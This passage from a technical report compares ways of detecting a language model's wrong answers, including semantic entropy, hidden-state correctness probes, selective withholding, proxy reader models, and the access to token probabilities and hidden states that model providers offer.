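The strictest threshold on semantic entropy is zero, which still accepts every question whose samples all agree. No threshold can therefore reduce selective risk below the error rate among those questions without withholding every answer. In the earlier example, 10 of the model's 40 unanimous answers were wrong, so the limit is 25%. *Pause and Reflect* describes such a case, in which a Gemma model gave so many unanimous wrong answers to mathematics problems that a system with a 5% target withheld every answer.

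Phillips and colleagues studied these confidently wrong answers in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They gave four models 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical exam questions. They split the questions into 70% for training, 15% for choosing thresholds and 15% for testing. They computed semantic entropy from ten samples, while the correctness probe used the hidden state at the last prompt token. A logistic regression combined the two scores. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

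| Model | Dataset | Model's accuracy | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | BioASQ | 48.3% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MedicalQA | 22.0% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | TriviaQA | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3 4B | BioASQ | 40.4% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
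| Qwen3 4B | MedicalQA | 23.3% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 36.4% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MedicalQA | 17.3% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| Ministral 8B | BioASQ | 50.3% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| Ministral 8B | MedicalQA | 23.3% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

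The problem is clearest for Qwen on TriviaQA, where many answers, both right and wrong, have a semantic entropy of zero. The correctness probe gives these answers different scores, often with higher risk for the wrong ones. Semantic entropy and the probe's score are only moderately correlated (0.54 for Qwen), so each adds information that the other lacks.

For Ministral on BioASQ, the combined scores could bring selective risk below 15% while the system still answered a useful share of questions, but no entropy method could. Adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791, but it improved the risk-coverage curve, shrinking the area between that curve and a perfect ranking's from 0.132 to 0.114. The combined score ranks answers slightly worse overall but is better at picking out the safest ones.

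Phillips and colleagues report that combining scores improves AUROC across all three datasets, but on average this holds for the entropy scores that take less compute and not for sampled semantic entropy. Adding the correctness probe to sampled semantic entropy raised AUROC in only five of the 12 rows. Its average AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.839 on TriviaQA, but fell from 0.760 to 0.744 on BioASQ and from 0.702 to 0.691 on MedicalQA.

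The losses probably come from how they trained the combination. The logistic regression learned from the probe's scores on the probe's own training questions. A probe with thousands of inputs and only 700 training examples can look almost perfect on those questions, so the regression would rely on it too much. Phillips and colleagues call this a mild bias, but Ministral's results on MedicalQA suggest a larger one. The combination's AUROC there was 0.628, and ignoring the probe would have kept it at 0.772. A developer can avoid this by training the combination on scores for questions that the probe wasn't trained on.

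The most useful result for replacing sampling comes from combining a semantic entropy probe with a correctness probe. The combination needs no samples when in use, and it averaged 0.824 on TriviaQA, almost the same as using ten samples. It scored lower than sampling on BioASQ (0.732 against 0.760) and MedicalQA (0.662 against 0.702).

Phillips and colleagues also measured how far the test error rate was from the target, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%.

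| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.411 |
| Correctness probe | 0.061 | 0.215 | 0.491 |
| Semantic entropy and correctness probe | 0.053 | 0.156 | 0.494 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.551 |
| Both probes | 0.063 | 0.179 | 0.498 |

On TriviaQA, a system using both semantic entropy and the correctness probe missed its target by an average of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for semantic entropy alone. But on MedicalQA, neither the correctness probe nor the combination reliably improved on semantic entropy. Phillips and colleagues attribute this to the models' low accuracy.

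The large MedicalQA numbers can be misleading because of how the researchers scored systems that withheld every answer. When no threshold met any target, they scored the system as if it had answered everything. For Gemma, six of the seven methods have the same value, 0.657, which is about the model's 83% error rate minus the average target. These six systems probably gave no answers, so they would be useless but not unsafe.

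The researchers set each threshold using only 150 questions, so some misses are due to chance, and they used the observed error rate without an upper bound. They also note that they tested only short answers and models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and that the correctness probe needs labelled answers.

Two other studies also find that hidden states and output-based scores can complement each other. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a probe on Qwen and the entropy of its first answer token had nearly the same AUROC (0.877 and 0.879), but combining them raised it by 0.07. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a system that used a hidden-state probe to choose which 70% of questions to answer got 92.6% of them right, compared with 88.4% using only surface features. Adding a second probe, which used the hidden states before the final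 answer, did not measurably improve a baseline that included agreement among four samples. That probe still separated right from wrong among unanimous answers with an AUROC of 0.69, although only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong.

### Stopping an answer midway

Obeso and colleagues used their token-level detector to stop generation as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, with a threshold of 0.5. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

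| Model | Accuracy of attempted answers, before and after | Questions attempted, before and after | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7%, 48.8% | 10.1%, 2.2% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9%, 50.4% | 76.1%, 19.1% | 55% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 18.6%, 37.6% | 29.5%, 7.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.1%, 23.2% | 59.8%, 9.2% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.5%, 11.3% | 79.4%, 11.2% | 71% |

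The share of questions that Llama 3.3 70B answered wrongly fell from 55% to 9%, but half the answers it still gave were wrong. The method also lost about half of the right answers, which Obeso and colleagues say makes it impractical for now.

Stopping at the first flag would work worse on long answers than on SimpleQA's short ones because of the false alarms described earlier. For 80% of accurate answers with 50 entities to finish without being stopped, the detector could wrongly flag only about one true entity in 225, assuming its mistakes are independent. Highlighting doubtful entities for the reader is more practical at current error rates.

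Stopping early saves computation when the model writes out long reasoning. The method in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) abandons reasoning that looks likely to fail. When set to abandon 60% to 80% of attempts, it stopped them after an average of 16 to 34 tokens. On new questions from the same dataset, the share it abandoned was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Withholding a chosen share of answers is easier to calibrate than reaching a chosen error rate, because it requires no correctness labels.

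### Flag, withhold, retrieve or sample

Withholding the answer is only one possible response to a high risk score. The next table compares the options for the 150 flagged answers in the worked example. Its figures are based on the assumptions that looking up the facts gives a right answer to 80% of the flagged questions, and that sampling catches 70% of wrong answers but also rejects 20% of right ones.

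| Response to a flag | Questions answered | Wrong answers returned | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the answer with a warning | 1,000 | 100, of which 60 carry a warning | None |
| Withhold | 850 | 40 | None |
| Look up the facts and answer again | 1,000 | 70 | 150 searches and new answers |
| Sample ten more answers | 940 | 58 | 1,500 answers |

A warning keeps every right answer available, but 60% of the warnings are false alarms, and users may learn to ignore them. Retrieval suits questions whose answers are in a searchable source. Sampling only the flagged answers restores some coverage, but it can't catch the 40 errors that the probe missed.

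Sampling is more useful when the probe is unsure. The system can use two thresholds, returning the 700 answers with the lowest risk, withholding the 50 with the highest, and using repeated sampling to check the 250 in between. In the first table in this section, the low-risk group contains 20 wrong answers and the middle group contains 50. Sampling rejects 35 of those 50 wrong answers and 40 of the middle group's 200 right ones. The system returns 875 answers, of which 35 are wrong, so the selective risk is 4.0%.

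If each sampled question needs N extra answers and the system samples a share q of questions, the average number of answers generated per question is

1 + Nq = 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5.

Sampling every question would require 11. With the same detection rates, it would also give a selective risk of 4.0%, but at only 75% coverage. This comparison assumes that sampling works equally well in all three groups. The cascade would do worse if its low-risk group contained many errors that sampling would have caught.

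Sampling can also cancel the benefit of a correctness probe when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. If the probe places such an answer in the middle group, all ten samples agree and the system returns it. Using the combined score in that group, instead of semantic entropy alone, reduces this risk.

Developers can also train the model itself to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training came mostly from better answers, not better decisions about when to abstain. Changing hidden states directly to make a model decline has a similar weakness. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a change strong enough to make Llama decline on 40 percentage points more of its confident errors also made it decline on 33 points more of its right answers. An external threshold leaves the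 model's answers unchanged, and the developer can adjust it without retraining.

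## Who can read the hidden states, and what others can do

A probe needs hidden states, but most developers who pay to use a model receive only the text it generates. The provider runs the model on its own computers. Developers' software sends questions to the model and gets answers through an application programming interface (API), and the provider decides what the API returns.

### Three levels of access

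| Access | What the developer receives | Uncertainty scores available |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The answers | Discrete semantic entropy, the model's own judgment of its answer, answer length |
| Token probabilities | Also the probability of each token written and of a few alternatives | Also perplexity, G-NLL and approximate token entropy |
| Hidden states (white-box access) | Also the numbers the model computes at every layer | Also probes, EigenScore and other hidden-state formulas |

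Repeated sampling needs only the model's text output, so it works with any model that gives varied answers. Asking the model to judge its own answer takes less computation, but it worked poorly on long text in tests by Obeso and colleagues.

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes what the middle level usually provides: the log probability of each output token and of up to five likely tokens at each position. These log probabilities are enough to compute perplexity and G-NLL exactly, but computing token entropy requires the whole distribution. For example, if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the top five have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy could be anywhere from 1.50 to 2.58 nats, depending on how the remaining 10% is spread over the other tokens.

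Token probabilities are also less useful for long answers. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found them unreliable for detecting false claims by Llama 3 8B, even when limited to tokens related to entities. In tests by Obeso and colleagues on the similar Llama 3.1 8B, scores based on token probabilities still did better than chance, but worse than a probe.

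### What the main providers return

Developers can no longer get token probabilities from OpenAI's most capable GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, requests can ask for token probabilities or set the temperature only when reasoning is off. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

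Developers can still sample answers from the reasoning models, but they can't change the temperature, and every sample includes new reasoning. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 20-token answer, ten extra samples add 10,200 tokens.

Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this compatibility layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves the matching response field empty. It doesn't return an error, so a program could run for some time before anyone noticed the missing numbers. Each request returns exactly one answer, so ten samples take ten requests. These limits apply to the compatibility layer, which Anthropic intends mainly for testing.

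Google added token probabilities and later withdrew them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests that had worked the day before now returned an error. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply, in August 2026, was that this was intended and that Gemini 3.X models no longer return token probabilities. This forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation and predates Gemini 4. OpenAI's guide likewise doesn't cover GPT-6.2.

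None of these providers' documents mentions an uncertainty score computed from hidden states, either as a product or for internal use. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes classifiers that check GPT-5.6's output for cyber and biological misuse during generation, and a system that monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment. These systems look for dangerous content or behaviour, not wrong answers, and the guide doesn't specify whether they use hidden states. A provider could add an uncertainty probe with almost no extra computation per answer and return one number without revealing the hidden states.

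### Who can run a probe

The provider can run a probe on any of its models. Anyone else needs a model with downloadable weights and software that gives access to its hidden states. Renting an open model from a hosting service may not provide that access. *Text Generation Inference*, a common server program for open models, returns token probabilities but usually not the full set of next-token scores, according to an answer in *Add scores output from TGI*. A developer who wants hidden states usually has to run the model with other software or modify the server.

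An outside evaluator, such as a government institute, can probe a closed model only if the provider cooperates. The provider could share the weights, let the evaluator work on the provider's computers, or run the evaluator's probe itself and return only the scores. For a linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the evaluator would send 4,096 weights and a bias, and get back one score per answer. Before that, the provider would have to share hidden states for the training questions so the evaluator could train the probe, or train it using the evaluator's labels.

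Choosing an open model for its hidden states means giving up some capability. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap varies by field. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. Someone whose hardware can run only a small open model gives up much more capability.

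A detector can make up for some of that. Suppose a closed model gets 8% of answers wrong and an open one gets 10% wrong. With the probe from the earlier worked example, the open model answers 85% of questions and gets 4.7% of those answers wrong. If withholding the other 15% is acceptable, the open model is the safer choice. But the closed model with repeated sampling might do better, so the developer should compare both systems at the same coverage.

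### Reading a closed model's answers with an open one

A developer can also run a question and a closed model's answer through an open model and apply a probe to the open model's hidden states. Training the probe requires labelled answers, but the provider only has to supply text. The open model processes the question and answer once, and the closed model doesn't have to generate extra answers.

The resulting score measures how well the text fits with what the reader has learned, not how uncertain the closed model was. Suppose two closed models both answer "Vienna" when asked where a composer was born, but one gives Vienna a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.5. The reader processes the same text in both cases, so the score is the same. The score can reflect the closed model's uncertainty only if the wording does, as in "possibly Vienna".

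If the closed model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, a reader model that has learned the correct answer may still flag the error. But the reader model may also flag correct answers about facts it hasn't learned, which is more likely when the closed model is much stronger.

Han and colleagues reported in *Simple Factuality Probes* that their probes, which used the hidden states of smaller open models, still worked on text from models outside the training data. This is encouraging for someone using a closed model, but the result concerns whether claims are true and doesn't show that the probes recover the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text.

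In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) compared classifiers trained to find the first token of each hallucinated passage in answers by Mistral 7B. Some classifiers used hidden states from Mistral itself, and others used hidden states from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, as it read the answers. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, for which chance is 0.005.

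| Classifier | Mistral's hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network over the whole answer | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| The same, with impossible label sequences ruled out | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention added | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT, a pretrained text model, with the same rule | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The smaller reader did better than Mistral with three of the five classifiers, and its best score was 0.021 higher than Mistral's. That lead is too small to show that reading from outside is better. The test contained only 57 first tokens of hallucinated passages, and Gupta and Buscaldi ran it with a single random seed. The choice of layers can also change a score by more than 0.021. When they tested SmolLM2 on its own text, replacing their selected layers with random ones raised the simplest classifier's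 score from 0.330 to 0.380.

The dataset also makes hallucinations easier for an outside reader to detect than they would be in answers to quiz questions. Mistral answered from supplied passages, and a statement counted as a hallucination if the passages didn't support it. A reader with the same passages can compare them with the answer even if it has learned nothing about the subject. To test whether a small reader can check a closed model's answers from memory, researchers would need to use questions without passages and report results separately for facts that the reader gets wrong.

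### Training a small model to imitate the closed one

A proxy model might estimate the closed model's uncertainty better if it first learned to imitate that model. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the proxy.

1. Send the target model 100 prompts, half of them from the dataset used for evaluation. Collect 15 answers to each, one at a temperature near zero and 14 at a higher temperature.
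2. Discard answers that are too short or repetitive. Keep the low-temperature answer and the nine others most similar to it.
3. Train small adapters in the proxy to reproduce these answers. A second network learns to tell the proxy's answers from the target's, and the proxy also learns to fool it.
4. For each new question, run the target's answer through the proxy and compute an uncertainty score.

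The score uses logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into next-token probabilities. At each token, Cui and colleagues take the K highest logits, set any negative ones to zero and call them α_1 to α_K, with a sum of α_0. They then multiply two quantities:

spread = −Σ (α_k/α_0) (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1))

lack of evidence = K / Σ (α_k + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The answer's score is the average product over the 20% of its tokens with the highest products. If two candidate tokens both have logits of 10, the spread is 0.67, the lack of evidence is 0.09 and the product is 0.06. If both logits are 2, the product is 0.19. The two tokens are equally likely in both cases, so token entropy would be the same.

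It isn't clear why the size of the logits should reflect what a model has learned. Ordinary next-token training depends only on the probabilities, which don't change if you add the same constant to every logit.

The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers. Semantic entropy used ten samples at temperature 0.5. The "own logits" column shows a similar score computed directly from the target model's logits, which is possible only for the two open models.

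| Target | Dataset | Semantic entropy | Own logits | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.496 | n/a | 0.808 |
| GPT-4 | BioASQ | 0.658 | n/a | 0.699 |
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.576 | n/a | 0.689 |
| Llama 2 70B | TruthfulQA | 0.539 | 0.722 | 0.802 |
| Llama 2 70B | BioASQ | 0.599 | 0.590 | 0.705 |
| Llama 2 70B | TriviaQA | 0.658 | 0.644 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3 32B | TruthfulQA | n/a | 0.660 | 0.748 |
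| Qwen3 32B | BioASQ | n/a | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3 32B | TriviaQA | n/a | 0.752 | 0.694 |

For GPT-4, the proxy averaged 0.732, compared with 0.620 for EigV, the best sampling method tested. The proxy's largest leads were on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat popular misconceptions that sampling can't detect.

But the small model had most of that performance before it was trained to imitate the target. On TruthfulQA with GPT-4 as the target, it scored 0.778 before that training and 0.808 afterwards. The gains for the other two targets were also between 0.02 and 0.03. The score therefore mainly measures how uncertain the small model is about the text, as it would with any other model reading it.

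The second step also removes much of the information about the target's uncertainty. Suppose the target says Vienna in its low-temperature answer and in nine of the other 14, and Prague in the remaining five. If the nine most similar answers all say Vienna, the proxy is trained on ten answers that agree, although a third of the original 15 said Prague. Cui and colleagues prove that a limited number of samples can represent the target's distribution, but their proof assumes the samples are drawn directly from it, without this filtering.

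On TriviaQA with Qwen3 32B, the target's own logits beat the proxy by 0.059. In the same test, plain token entropy from the proxy scored 0.713, higher than the more elaborate formula. A developer could therefore start with token entropy from an untrained open reader and train a proxy only if training improves results on their own questions.

Building a proxy takes 1,500 answers from the target model, the same number as sampling ten answers to each of 150 live questions. That is little work for a busy service, but the developer has to repeat it for each new target.

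### When the model changes

A provider can replace a model within months. OpenAI announced that it would shut down one GPT-5.1 chat model on 23 July 2026 and its GPT-5.2 successor 18 days later, on 10 August. After such a change, a proxy imitates a model that no longer exists, and the developer also needs to recheck the thresholds for sampling. A probe on an open reader has an advantage because the developer can keep the reader unchanged, so the probe's weights still fit. However, the new closed model will make different mistakes, so the developer must measure the error rate again.

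A probe trained on one model's hidden states has to be retrained when a separately trained model replaces that one. If the new model's hidden states have a different length, the probe's old weights can't be applied. Even if the length is the same, the 500th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 500th in the other's.

A probe trained before fine-tuning may still work afterward, because the fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights. Du and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements changed little after post-training. But they used ready-made statements, and fine-tuning can change which questions the model gets wrong.

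Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly changes every hidden state. Suppose the probe's scores for right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with averages 1.4 standard deviations apart. Adding random noise to the scores, with 0.3 times their standard deviation, would lower AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.83. But if every score rose by half a standard deviation, a threshold that used to flag 10% of right answers would flag 22%. The developer therefore has to check the threshold as well as the AUROC.

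After fine-tuning or quantising a model, the developer can first check the probe without new labels, by running a saved set of labelled questions and answers through both versions and comparing the probe's scores. If the probe ranks the answers very differently, it needs retraining. Even if the ranking is similar, the developer needs to label some answers from the new version, because the saved answers don't contain its mistakes. A few hundred labelled answers may be enough to reset the threshold or retrain a correctness probe. Retraining an entropy probe needs no correctness labels, but the developer has to sample answers to the training questions again.
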